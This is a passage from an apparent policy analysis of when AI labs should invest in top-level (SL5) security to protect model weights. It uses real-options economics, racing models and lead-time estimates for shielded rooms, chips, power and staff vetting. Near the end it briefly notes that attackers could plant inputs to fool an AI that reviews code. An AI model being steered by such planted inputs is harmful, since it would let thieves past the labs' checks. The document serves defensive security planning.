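A defender may not notice a theft, and so may learn nothing from it. Public evidence doesn't help either, since there was no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whatever anyone did with the land. A government that delays installing filters can still measure the acidity of a lake every year. A lab that delays building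 a secure facility learns about its own models in the same way, but learns little about thieves, so the value of waiting comes mainly from better knowledge of the arrival date and of suitable defences.

Finally, a single theft may do most of the harm, whereas pollution builds up gradually, so delaying controls by a year adds roughly a year's damage. If the chance of a successful theft during exposure is, for illustration, 2 per cent a month, the chance of at least one theft is about 22 per cent after a year and 38 per cent after two.

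But the analogy with a lake is weaker for AI models, because a lab replaces its best model within months, while a lake is still the same lake ten years later. The thief keeps the stolen model but loses the advantage it gave as newer models replace it. A facility that opens after the theft still protects the next model.

### How fast a stolen model loses its value

In Pindyck's formula, damage that wears off very quickly is in effect reversible, so the argument for early action disappears. A stolen model loses its value as the lab releases better models and other developers publish models that are nearly as good. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, so a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one.

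That difference is small when measured in time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in one index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published in June, put the average lag since January at four months. Epoch AI noted that the lag in index points was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. At the start of December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

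The lag is longer in cyberattack and defence skills, which matter more to a state. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate of four to seven months from the UK government's AI institute. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number for the lag doesn't show which abilities the open models have and which they lack. This matters here because a thief is likely to want particular abilities rather than a good average.

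The speed at which a stolen model loses its value can greatly affect the decision. The invented lab should build now instead of waiting a year if waiting would raise the chance of theft by more than 1.1 percentage points. That limit was based on a loss of $1,320 million. Suppose this figure assumed that a stolen model would stay ahead of open-weight models for a year and do $110 million of harm a month. If open-weight models catch up in four months, the loss falls to $440 million and the limit roughly triples to 3.4 points, which is a serious argument for waiting.

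Published comparisons understate the lag, however, because the only closed models they cover are ones the labs have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competition between AI firms, includes a delay between what a firm has internally and what the public can see. A thief inside the network would target the internal model. If that model is three months ahead of the released one, and open-weight models are four months behind the released one, the thief gains seven months over open-weight models.

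A stolen research insight, such as a cheaper way of training, can improve every model the thief trains until other people find it too or the thief would have discovered it anyway. Its value therefore lasts longer than that of one set of weights, though nobody has measured by how much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights may still erase a large part of the leader's advantage.

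As Thiergart argued, a rival at the same level has the strongest reason to slow a lab down through sabotage, and a ruined training run costs the lab the same however far free models lag behind. The lab can reverse much of this harm by training again. The harm becomes hard to reverse if nobody notices the sabotage, because a lab that uses one model to produce data for the next may pass the corruption on.

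The strongest reply to the decay argument concerns models that can automate AI research. If a model doubles the pace of research, one of the signs Anthropic uses to define its threshold, a thief with enough computing power can do eight months of ordinary work in a four-month lead. By the time open-weight models match the stolen one, the thief has moved on to something better. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* retells a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which China steals the weights of an advanced model in February 2027 and sets off a sprint to copy and scale it. The scenario is a forecast and proves nothing, but the mechanism is plausible. However, a thief without many chips can't exploit the model this way, and the lab's own research speeds up as well.

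A stolen model loses value quickly today, but will probably lose it much more slowly once models can do research. Delaying very expensive security measures is reasonable for the weights of current models. A lab that assumes the same rate of loss when planning for models that can do research will wait too long.

### Who bears the loss

The $1,320 million in the example is the lab's own loss and leaves out the harm to others that IAPS expects private firms to neglect. If that harm is, again for illustration, $1,680 million, the total loss is $3,000 million. Waiting a year still saves $15 million, so society is better off if the lab builds now when delay would raise the chance of theft by more than 0.5 percentage points. The lab, counting only its own loss, does better to wait unless the rise exceeds 1.1 points. If a year's delay adds 0.8 points, the lab waits because the added risk costs it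 about $11 million in expectation, less than the $15 million it saves, although the expected loss to society is $24 million.

In this case the lab has calculated correctly. In Sims and Finnoff's terms, building defences becomes worthwhile later for the lab than for society, so more thefts happen before the lab builds. The lab's forecasts may be as good as anyone's, and better ones would not remove this difference. Economists call the harm these thefts do to others an externality.

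*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates ransomware attacks by 50 criminal groups on 5,000 firms, and its results suggest that firms can do badly even when each one chooses optimally for itself. Each group could target 100 firms per round. In each round, every firm invested in security, bought insurance or did nothing, depending on which it estimated had the lowest expected loss. Security spending made an attack less likely to succeed, with diminishing returns, and much of its effect wore off by the next round. Many of the inputs, such as ransom sizes and typical security budgets, came from industry data.

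In simulations by Hastings and Sethumadhavan, firms that were free to choose how much to spend on security lost everything in all 100 runs. Most firms did nothing early on, and the average chance of stopping an attack fell from 28 per cent to almost zero. Criminals spent about $300 billion and took about $17 trillion. Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every firm to spend a minimum share of its resources on security in each round.

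| Required minimum | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | Firms lost everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
| 1% | Firms still lost everything, mostly to security spending |
| 2% | Attacks stopped early, and firms kept a sizeable part of their wealth |
| 3–5% | Attacks stopped, but firms spent more on security than they needed to |

With a 2 per cent minimum, firms spent less on security in total than with a 1 per cent minimum. Within about ten rounds, the average firm could stop more than 70 per cent of attacks, and the criminals, who had not yet had time to grow rich, could not afford to continue. With a 1 per cent minimum, the criminals survived by robbing small and weakly defended firms, then used the proceeds to attack everyone else. Compulsory insurance changed little. Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that security is a weakest-link game, in which the group's outcome depends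 largely on its least protected member.

The 2 per cent figure does not carry over to AI labs. It is about twice what ordinary firms spend, and it worked by bankrupting criminals who attack for profit, whereas a state that wants a model will keep paying for attacks. There are also only a handful of leading labs, and the simulation represents all security measures by a single curve, so it doesn't distinguish a software fix from a building. In most runs, wealth only moved between players. When the researchers let firms' wealth grow by 1 per cent or more per round, the firms prospered even though their security fell to zero. Hastings and Sethumadhavan decline to draw strong conclusions from this, but it is relevant to a fast-growing industry.

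The weakest-link idea probably does apply. If three labs have models of similar ability, a state needs to break into only one of them. A lab that pays for SL5 when the others don't protects its own secrets but does little to stop the state from getting a model of that ability. Its investment is worth more if the other labs invest too, which gives each lab a reason to wait for the rest. A common minimum level of security would remove that reason.

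### Racing and waiting

Competition affects the value of waiting more directly in a race. David Tan, a finance scholar, gave his model of such a race the name "suicide region" in December 2025. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a title he gave to an extended version from May 2026, studies two players who compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first is the leader. The system is safe with probability π, which rises the longer the players spend on safety research. If it is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe of cost D. Deployment costs I, the prize is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of it. The payoffs are

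leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Leading is better than following when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). The suicide region lies between these two thresholds, where each player deploys at an expected loss because letting the other deploy would be worse.

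Suppose I is $100 billion, π is 80 per cent and S is zero. The table also gives the value at which a planner who counts both players' losses would deploy.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Players race above | Leader expects a gain above | Planner deploys above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $125 billion | $375 billion | $625 billion |
| $2,000 billion | $125 billion | $625 billion | $1,125 billion |

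Doubling the size of the catastrophe does not delay the race. If both players waited, more research would make the system safer, but neither can get that benefit by waiting alone. A player who thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium.

Tan's result depends on strong assumptions. The follower gets almost nothing, and the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at one moment, so volatility does not affect them. Tan does not price the option to wait, which he leaves to later work. He acknowledges that in a model by Weeds (2002), enough uncertainty could lead both rivals to hold back. He also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that cooperation can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while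 his describes a race already under way.

Applied to security, the model at first suggests that a race leads labs to buy computing power sooner and protection later, because both draw on the same budget. But money may not be the tightest limit. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. A $100 million facility is small by comparison, although a real SL5 site may cost far more. Engineers and research speed are harder to replace than money, and security takes both, as Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 product engineers showed.

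But theft differs from Tan's catastrophe because the leader loses and the follower gains, so the term does not cancel. Suppose that, in the $1,000 billion case, the follower has a 30 per cent chance of stealing the leader's system, and that a theft would shift the difference between their payoffs by $300 billion. Leading then becomes attractive only above (100 + 0.3 × 300) / 0.8, or about $238 billion, instead of $125 billion. The leader should be willing to pay up to $90 billion to remove the risk completely. A theft would shift payoffs more when the winner takes more, so a race should increase the value of security to a lab that is clearly ahead.

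A lab that is behind has less worth stealing and loses ground whenever security slows its research. Labs that are tied have to pay for security before they know whether they will have a lead to protect. Racing therefore weakens security most at labs that trail slightly, which may still have models a state would want.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to require developers to post collateral, which they forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The second is to share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe of $1,000 billion, giving the follower 40 per cent would raise the race threshold to the planner's $625 billion. Collateral could also work for security, because an inspector can check whether a lab has met a required security level before it trains a model. A penalty for losing a model deters little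 if the theft may never come to light.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the more it gains by breaking an agreement to slow down, because it can build a larger lead before a rival responds. Strong security could help a firm hide its progress for longer, so inspections would also be useful for letting outsiders see that progress. Inspectors need a settled standard to check security against, however, and the Task Force's standard for SL5 is still a draft.

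## How long high security takes to build

The draft SL5 standard starts with the measures that take a long time to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues left the rest, including most of the controls that labs can copy from existing government rules, to later versions. They argue that meeting the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 requires starting now, because nobody can add a shielded building or a new chip feature at short notice.

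Public estimates of the total time range from about two to five years, and none comes with a detailed schedule. RAND concluded in 2024 that some of the work "may require years to implement", partly because it depends on products that did not yet exist, such as a sealed hardware module that would hold a model's weights and let customers use the model without exposing them. Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that RAND's work suggested some of the research could take as long as five years, though he could not judge whether the figure was right. Thiergart said in May 2025 that her group was aiming for three years, preferably less, and that the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two.

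Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, has proposed a national security sprint in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The White House would coordinate the work across government for two to three years. For buildings, Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train them, then full-scale construction costing tens of billions of dollars. Each step depends on the one before, and Nevo sets no completion date for full-scale construction. Two to three years would be very tight for all three steps.

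These are the judgements of people who want labs to invest earlier. The times for the separate parts are a better guide, but those for buildings, electrical equipment and chips vary so much that a lab can only give rough ranges until it has quotes from its suppliers.

### Shielded rooms and the buildings around them

The draft requires all equipment on the SL5 network, and every place from which staff can access the network, to be inside a "Red Zone", a room that meets the ICD 705 rules for sensitive intelligence. If researchers use the network from a city office, that office needs such a room too, so a lab may have to build at several sites.

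The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous, soundproof barrier, normally without windows. Ducts, pipes and cables must pass through without breaking the barrier. Shielding stops the computers' radio emissions from leaking, and separate power equipment stops an eavesdropper from inferring their activity from the power line. People enter through two interlocking doors, one at a time. If sensitive material is out in the open, guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes. Racks that process the weights need further shielding that cuts the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

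An ordinary room of this kind takes roughly six to eighteen months from design to approval. The shielding is part of the structure, so designers have to finish its design before builders start, and nobody can test it until the room is closed up. A data hall probably takes longer, because it needs far more power and cooling, which means more openings in the shielding.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how much shielding the racks need, whether the weights need a separate rack, room or building, and whether Red Zones may share power and cooling. A lab that builds before they settle these design questions has to guess the answers. It can still choose a site in the meantime, because that choice depends more on the fences and guarded areas around a Red Zone than on the details inside.

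The draft removes one administrative delay by letting the lab's own security chief, rather than a government inspector, approve the room. However, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-approval provides meaningful assurance.

The shell of a large data centre, the building without its computers, usually takes one to two years to build. According to the consultancy PwC, projects fall behind schedule where one contractor's work meets another's, for example when an owner changes the specification after ordering equipment with a long delivery time. A lab that adds shielded halls halfway through construction makes this kind of change.

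Companies can build ordinary data centres much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI brought a cluster of 100,000 AI chips into service in Memphis in 122 days. It used an empty factory and ran gas turbines on site because the grid could not yet supply enough power. This is good evidence that a determined company can finish the ordinary part of the work in months. It is weaker evidence about SL5, because xAI did not have to shield the building or vet the people who worked in it.

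### Electricity

A large site needs transformers to lower the grid's voltage to a level its equipment can use. Few factories make the biggest ones, and they build each to order. Recent buyers have commonly waited two to four years. A new grid connection can take as long, because the utility has to study the extra load and sometimes build new lines.

This work can run alongside the building's design, since the order depends mainly on how much power the site will use. A lab can also take over a site that already has power, or generate its own, as xAI did. Nevo suggests that the government could hold reserves of critical AI components, as it does with oil, and the same would work for transformers.

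### Security features in chips

The draft calls for protected AI chips, each with a secret identity that its maker builds in during manufacture. Each chip would use this identity to prove that it is genuine and runs approved code. It would also control access to its own memory, encrypt everything it sends to other chips and detect tampering.

Engineers have to build most of these features into a chip's design before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A new chip takes roughly two to four years from early design to delivery in large numbers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell labs to approach chip makers early in the design process. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, but it designs several at once, so a feature requested today would probably first appear in a product two or more generations ahead.

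A lab can shorten the wait by doing some of the work in software. For example, it can run only large blocks of code that it has already checked, alone and in combination. This prevents an attacker from combining several harmless, approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. It needs no help from the chip maker, but it adds work for the lab's engineers and doesn't protect against someone who physically opens the chip. Guards and locked rooms partly make up for that, but they don't protect against a chip that an attacker altered in the factory.

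Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time for deployment. The 2028 or 2029 target may therefore depend as much on the decisions of a few chip makers as on those of the labs.

### Isolated networks

A lab can buy the cables and switches for an isolated network in weeks, but changing how its researchers work takes much longer. The SL5 network contains "Weight Enclaves", the only systems that may handle the weights of protected models. Each enclave occupies one building and runs only tested and approved code, so researchers can't write and try out code inside as they normally would.

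Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. A thief who had beaten every other defence would need about 23 days to send them out at one megabyte per second, and about 231 days at a tenth of that speed. But the lab's own results have to leave through the same channel, so before it can set the limit, it needs to learn how much data its work has to send out. It can only learn this through trials with real researchers.

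Training a model at several sites is harder still, because anything too large for the channel has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training across distant sites. Incoming data is also slower to use, because it has to wait in a separate staging area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious.

The best public evidence on timing is Anthropic's miniature environment, which went from plan to working prototypes in about eight months while other security work had priority. The company's doubts about isolated networks suggest that a full version would take more than one or two years. Such trials can run alongside other work, though, because they don't need a shielded building or new chips.

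### Vetting and government clearances

Government clearances are the only component with official statistics on how long they take. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most US background investigations, and ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, has published the agency's latest average times for employees of private contractors.

| Stage | Top Secret, days | Secret, days |
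|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

A Top Secret clearance takes eight months. Once the investigation is finished, officials spend more than half of that total deciding whether to grant the clearance.

Older figures look better because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) put the average for the fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret-level investigations at 60 days in the spring of 2026, down from a peak of 157. The council is the government body in charge of vetting reform. If all cases together average 97 days, the slowest 10 per cent must average about 430. This is a rough calculation, since the 60-day figure covers all applicants and the 97-day figure only contractors. Still, a lab that needs ten particular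 engineers should expect one of them to wait more than a year for the investigation alone, and should start more cases than it has posts.

Claims of progress need some caution. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that much of the data published for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. The council's data do show investigations getting faster when measured consistently, but the number of pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer.

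DCSA expects AI to speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who describes using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and passing the results to a human. Even if AI cut the investigation to zero days, the average Top Secret clearance would still take 146 days unless officials also changed how they start and decide cases.

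Employers can save time by letting people start work before vetting ends. The council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers under vetting start this way, after early checks such as fingerprints and a clean application form, although only about half of agencies supplied data. The target for this early approval is 45 days for most high-risk cases by the end of fiscal year 2028. Early approval suits ordinary jobs better than those with access to a lab's model weights, but a lab could train new staff on less sensitive systems while they wait.

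Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry. Many of the labs' technical staff are also not US citizens, and she thinks the labs can't replace them. The draft standard therefore relies on private vetting, with five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the government's. For the top two levels, vetters also interview candidates and their references. The lab screens people again every 13 to 18 months.

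Private vetting avoids the government's queue and would probably take weeks or a few months, though nobody has published times for it. It is weaker, however, because private vetters can use only records that are legally open to them. If it is not good enough for SL5, a lab would need some government involvement, such as a classified contract, and probably clearances for both the company and its staff. DCSA aims to process 90 per cent of company clearances, including checks on foreign ownership, within 14 days of receiving the paperwork. If it meets that target, employee clearances will still be the slower step.

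Staff vetting can run during construction, but it can delay everything that comes later. Only people at the top sensitivity level may enter a Red Zone unescorted. At least two of them must be there at all times, and they must escort everyone else, including the technicians who install and repair equipment. A lab with too few vetted people can therefore finish a building and barely be able to use it.

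### Checks on suppliers

The supply-chain rules require a lab to list its suppliers, check them continuously and write the same security terms into contracts down to subcontractors. It also has to inspect critical parts, with X-rays for example, and test a sample of its AI chips before accepting a delivery. Thiergart and colleagues give no times for any of this. The contracts can be drawn up while the building is being designed, but the inspections have to wait until the hardware arrives, so they add time at the end of the schedule.

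Skipping these checks can lose far more time than it saves. The United States began building a new embassy in Moscow in 1979. Soviet workers cast its concrete sections off site without American supervision and hid listening devices in them. Work stopped in 1985, and the building opened only in 2000, after the Americans had replaced the top floors.

Moving the whole supply chain to the United States would remove some of these risks, but Thiergart says there isn't time. She would accept foreign parts and add other safeguards. One example in the draft is encrypting links between sites with two devices in a row from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

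### The critical path

A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence. It sets the opening date, so speeding up other steps doesn't bring that date forward. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab starts everything on the same day. Chips with new security features take 36 months, electrical equipment 30, a shielded building 24, network trials 15, and recruiting and vetting the first staff 12. Installation and final tests take another three months after the last of these is finished. The table shows what happens as the lab removes one bottleneck after another.

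| What the lab does | What it waits for longest | Months to opening | Opening date if it starts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds everything new | Chips | 39 | March 2030 |
| Uses chips already on sale | Electrical equipment | 33 | September 2029 |
| Also takes a site that has power | Shielded building | 27 | March 2029 |
| Also converts an existing building in 12 months | Network trials | 18 | June 2028 |

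On these figures, a lab that starts now misses the Task Force's target if it waits for new chips. It meets the target if it uses existing chips, but these protect less well against an attacker who gets into the room or tampers with the hardware. The two-year lead time for the hypothetical lab's $100 million facility is reasonable if the site has power and the lab buys chips already on the market. It is too short if either the power supply or the chips must be developed from scratch.

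The order of the bottlenecks is more reliable than the dates. Chips and electrical equipment are probably the first bottlenecks for most labs, so a lab that can afford only a few early steps should talk to chip makers and arrange its power supply before it pays builders to work faster.

### Which delays money and priority can shorten

Some of these delays are physical. A factory needs months to make a chip after tapeout, and a transformer takes time to wind and test. An urgent order can move ahead of other customers' orders, which delays them, but the work itself takes nearly as long. Other delays are administrative, such as the 146 days that officials spend starting and deciding a Top Secret case, much of the wait for a grid connection, and building permits. A government that made SL5 a priority could shorten these without building anything. Thiergart suggests offering labs cheaper power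 or exemptions from building rules if they reach a given security level.

Construction can go much faster when a project has high priority. The US Army built the Pentagon in 16 months during the Second World War, partly by starting construction before the architects had finished their drawings. A secure site can overlap its steps in the same way, but mistakes cost more to fix than in an ordinary office, and a gap in the shielding may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

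AI is likely to help most with software. Nevo notes that the code at leading labs can run to billions of lines, and wants the government to develop better tools for rewriting insecure programs and proving that they work as intended. AI agents could speed up the rewriting, the proofs, and the tests that code must pass before it enters an enclave. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant inputs designed to fool an AI that reviews code, so a lab can't leave the checking entirely to AI. Faster programming would also help only partly with the network trials, because researchers have to get used to new ways of working.

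| Component | Typical time | Source | Main cause of the delay | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room built to ICD 705 | 6–18 months, probably more for a data hall | Rough industry range | Physical, plus approval | Early design, approval by the lab itself |
| Data-centre shell | 1–2 years | Rough industry range | Physical | An existing building, overlapping steps |
| Transformers and grid connection | 2–4 years | Rough industry range | Factory capacity, utility queues | A site with power, on-site generation, reserves |
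| Security features in chips | 2–4 years | Rough industry range; "years" in Thiergart and colleagues | Physical, plus chip makers' priorities | Early requests, software safeguards on existing chips |
| Isolated network | 8 months to prototypes, probably more than 1–2 years in full | Anthropic's experience | Changing how researchers work | Early trials, AI-assisted software work |
| Top Secret clearance | 243 days | ClearanceJobs | Administrative | Early approval, faster decisions, more candidates |
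| Secret clearance | 197 days | ClearanceJobs | Administrative | The same |
| Private vetting | Probably weeks to a few months | Estimate; no published figure | Administrative | Starting before the building is ready |
| Supply-chain checks | No published figure | Described by Thiergart and colleagues | Administrative, then physical inspection | Early contracts, suppliers checked in advance |

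## How lead times change the value of waiting

The calculations in the earlier sections assume that an investment takes effect as soon as the firm decides to make it. The consultants start work on the day the company hires them, and Pindyck's widget factory produces as soon as the firm pays for it. High security takes between two and five years to build, so a lab that waits for news before deciding to build still faces the whole lead time. Delaney of King's Business School notes that economists have written surprisingly little about this case.

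### Good news matters when building takes time

The widget factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $100 now and will sell for either $150 or $50 from next year. When the firm could build at once, raising the $150 price did not change the option value of waiting.

Suppose instead that the factory takes a year to build. A firm that builds now sells its first widget in year one. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen sells its first in year two, so it misses a year of high prices. The table shows the result at the same 10 per cent discount rate, with the bad price fixed at $50.

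| Good price | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year | Option value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $200 | $318 | $118 |
| $200 | $450 | $545 | $95 |
| $300 | $950 | $1,000 | $50 |
| $410 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |

If the good price is above $410, the firm should build now, even though it would lose money if the price fell to $50. Bernanke's rule that only bad news gives waiting its value therefore holds only if the firm can build instantly. For a lab, an early arrival date is like a high widget price, because that is when a secure site is most valuable and a year's delay does the most harm.

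### Projects that a firm can pause

Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (working paper 1985, journal article 1987) models a factory that a firm pays for in steps. The factory costs $6 million, and the firm can usefully spend no more than $1 million a year, so building takes at least six years. The factory earns nothing until it is complete. The value of a finished factory follows a geometric Brownian motion, as in McDonald and Siegel's model, and the firm can stop and restart work at no cost. Each instalment therefore buys an option to pay the next one.

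With a riskless interest rate of 2 per cent, a cost of delay δ of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, they find that the firm should start only when a finished factory would be worth at least $11.02 million today, about twice the $5.65 million present value of the payments. If the firm could build the factory instantly, the threshold would be $8.6 million. The threshold falls as work proceeds, to $7.03 million with $4 million still to pay and $1.82 million with $1 million still to pay.

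A higher cost of delay, δ, has two opposite effects here. It makes waiting more expensive, which is a reason to start sooner, but it also makes a slow project worth less, because the firm goes without the factory's income during construction. The required value falls from $20.09 million to $11.02 million when δ rises from 2 to 6 per cent, then rises again to $12.81 million when δ reaches 12 per cent.

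Milne and Whalley (1996), in *New Analysis of a Model of Time to Build*, found a mistake in these calculations. A firm that can stop when the news turns bad risks less by starting, so the right to pause should lower the required value. Majd and Pindyck's numerical method missed this effect because it left out one of the conditions for an optimal plan. Milne and Whalley first solve the case in which the firm can choose when to start but can't pause. It should start when the value of a finished factory reaches

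V = β/(β − 1) · e^(δT) · C

Here T is the building time, C is the present value of the payments, and β is as in McDonald and Siegel's formula. The factor e^(δT) accounts for the income the firm misses while it builds. In the example, that factor is 1.43, so the firm breaks even at a value of about $8.1 million. The margin β/(β − 1) is also 1.43, which raises the required value to $11.6 million, close to Majd and Pindyck's figure. If the firm can pause construction at no cost, the correct value lies between $8.1 million and $11.6 million.

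The right to pause matters more when building takes longer. With a risk-free rate of 4 per cent, a cost of delay of 12 per cent and a volatility of 50 per cent, a firm that can't pause should wait until the project is worth about 2.2 times its break-even value. If the firm can pause freely, the threshold is about 1.6 times break-even for a three-year project and less than 1.1 times for a twelve-year one. Milne and Whalley (2000), in their published correction, *'Time to build, option value and investment decisions'*, conclude that the simple net present value rule is sometimes a suitable first guide.

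A secure site takes a long time to build and has a high cost of delay, both of which shrink the margin. But a lab that halts a half-built site may lose its contractors and its place in the queue for transformers, and the site will open later. Majd and Pindyck mention the costs of keeping a half-finished project going but leave them out for simplicity. On these figures, the right margin for a three-year site is probably between 1.6 and 2.2.

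### When uncertainty hastens investment

Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) found that more uncertainty about prices can lead a firm to invest sooner. In their model, revenue starts a fixed time after the firm invests, and the firm can abandon the project. Greater uncertainty makes both higher and lower prices possible. The firm can escape low prices by abandoning the project, but it can profit from high prices only if it has already invested when they come. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, stresses that the result depends on the right to abandon, which limits the firm's losses.

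Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, changed the model so that he could solve it algebraically instead of numerically. With a short lead time, uncertainty always reduces investment. With a long one, the relationship is an upside-down U, so some uncertainty encourages investment and a lot discourages it. The abstract of an earlier working paper, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, applies the upside-down U to the profit level at which the firm invests, which would mean that some uncertainty discourages investment and a lot encourages it. In both versions, a longer lead time widens the range over which uncertainty encourages investment.

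The evidence from firms is mixed. Most of the studies that Jeon reviews found that uncertainty reduces investment. As an exception, Marmer and Slade (2018) studied US copper mines and found that uncertainty encouraged investment in projects that took time to build. When they estimated Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, however, they found no simple relationship between uncertainty and investment.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models a problem closer to a lab's, because its firm minimises costs instead of maximising profits. The firm is an electric utility that must meet growing but uncertain demand. Each kilowatt of idle capacity costs it $100 a year, and each kilowatt of shortage costs $250. It expects demand to grow by 350 megawatts a year. Each new plant has a fixed cost of $100 million, so the utility builds a few large plants instead of many small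 ones.

If a plant takes one year to build, raising the standard deviation of demand from 10 to 450 megawatts makes the utility start the next plant about a year later on average. If a plant takes eight years, the same increase makes it start slightly earlier. The utility can fix a shortage quickly when lead times are short, so its main worry is idle plants, but when lead times are long it also has to worry about running short for years.

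Bar-Ilan and colleagues also prove that, if the discount rate is zero and the lead time is longer than a critical length h*, the utility's best plan is the one it would choose if it knew demand in advance:

h* = √( 2kq / (p · g · (p + q)) )

Here k is the fixed cost of a plant, q the yearly cost of idle capacity, p the yearly cost of a shortage and g the yearly growth of demand. In the example, h* is 0.81 years, or about ten months. If a shortage cost only $10 per kilowatt, h* would be 7.2 years. With an eight-year lead time, the same increase in uncertainty still raises the utility's average yearly cost by 7 per cent, or nearly $30 million, but the utility can't reduce that cost by starting earlier or later.

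A shortage of security harms a lab far more than an idle site does, so the critical lead time for a lab would probably be short. The result doesn't carry over fully, though. The utility keeps building plants to meet growing demand, so it soon needs any plant it built too early. But a lab prepares for a single arrival date, so a site that opens too early may stand half-empty for years.

### Where models of profit fit a lab badly

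Apart from the utility, the firms in these models build in order to earn. Three of their features can mislead a lab.

In the profit models, today's income predicts income on the day the factory opens fairly well. But a lab's losses from weak security may jump when its models reach the threshold capability, so a lab facing a three-year lead time has to estimate those losses three years ahead.

The right to abandon also protects a lab less than it protects the firm in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. Much as in that model, a lab that builds too early can limit its loss, by cancelling the site or using it as an ordinary data centre if the threshold capability turns out to be far away. But a lab that builds too late has no way to limit its loss, because it can't undo a theft.

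Finally, a factory that opens a year late usually earns most of its profits a year later, losing only part of their value to discounting. A lab whose site opens a year late is protected in later years but can't recover the year of protection it missed, and a theft in that year may do much more than one year's harm.

### A deadline for the opening date

A simple rule for a lab is to compare the cost of opening a site too early with the cost of opening it too late. Suppose the lab starts a site on date S and pays its cost, K, that day. The site opens L years later and then costs m a year in running costs and lost research productivity. F(t) is the probability that the threshold capability arrives before date t. After it arrives, each year without the site costs the lab an expected loss of d.

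If the lab starts one day later, it keeps K for another day and saves a day's interest, rK/365. The site also opens a day later, which saves m/365. But if the threshold capability has already arrived by the opening date, S + L, the lab has one more day of exposure. The expected cost of that day is F(S + L) · d/365. The best start date is the one at which the savings equal the expected cost:

F(S + L) = (rK + m) / d

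The lab should wait if the probability on the left is lower than the ratio on the right, and start at once if it is higher, in which case it should ideally have started earlier.

Suppose, for illustration, that the site costs $1,000 million, the discount rate is 12 per cent, m is $300 million and d is $4,000 million. Interest on the cost of the site is $120 million a year, so the ratio is (120 + 300)/4,000, or 10.5 per cent. The site should therefore open by the 10.5th percentile of the forecast, the date before which the lab sees a 10.5 per cent chance of arrival. If isolation did not slow research and the site cost nothing to run, m would be zero and the site should open by the 3rd percentile.

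The $4,000 million would follow from a 2 per cent monthly chance of theft, or about 22 per cent a year, and a loss of $18,600 million from each theft. That loss is far larger than the one in the earlier example, but a thief would also gain far more from a model that can automate AI research.

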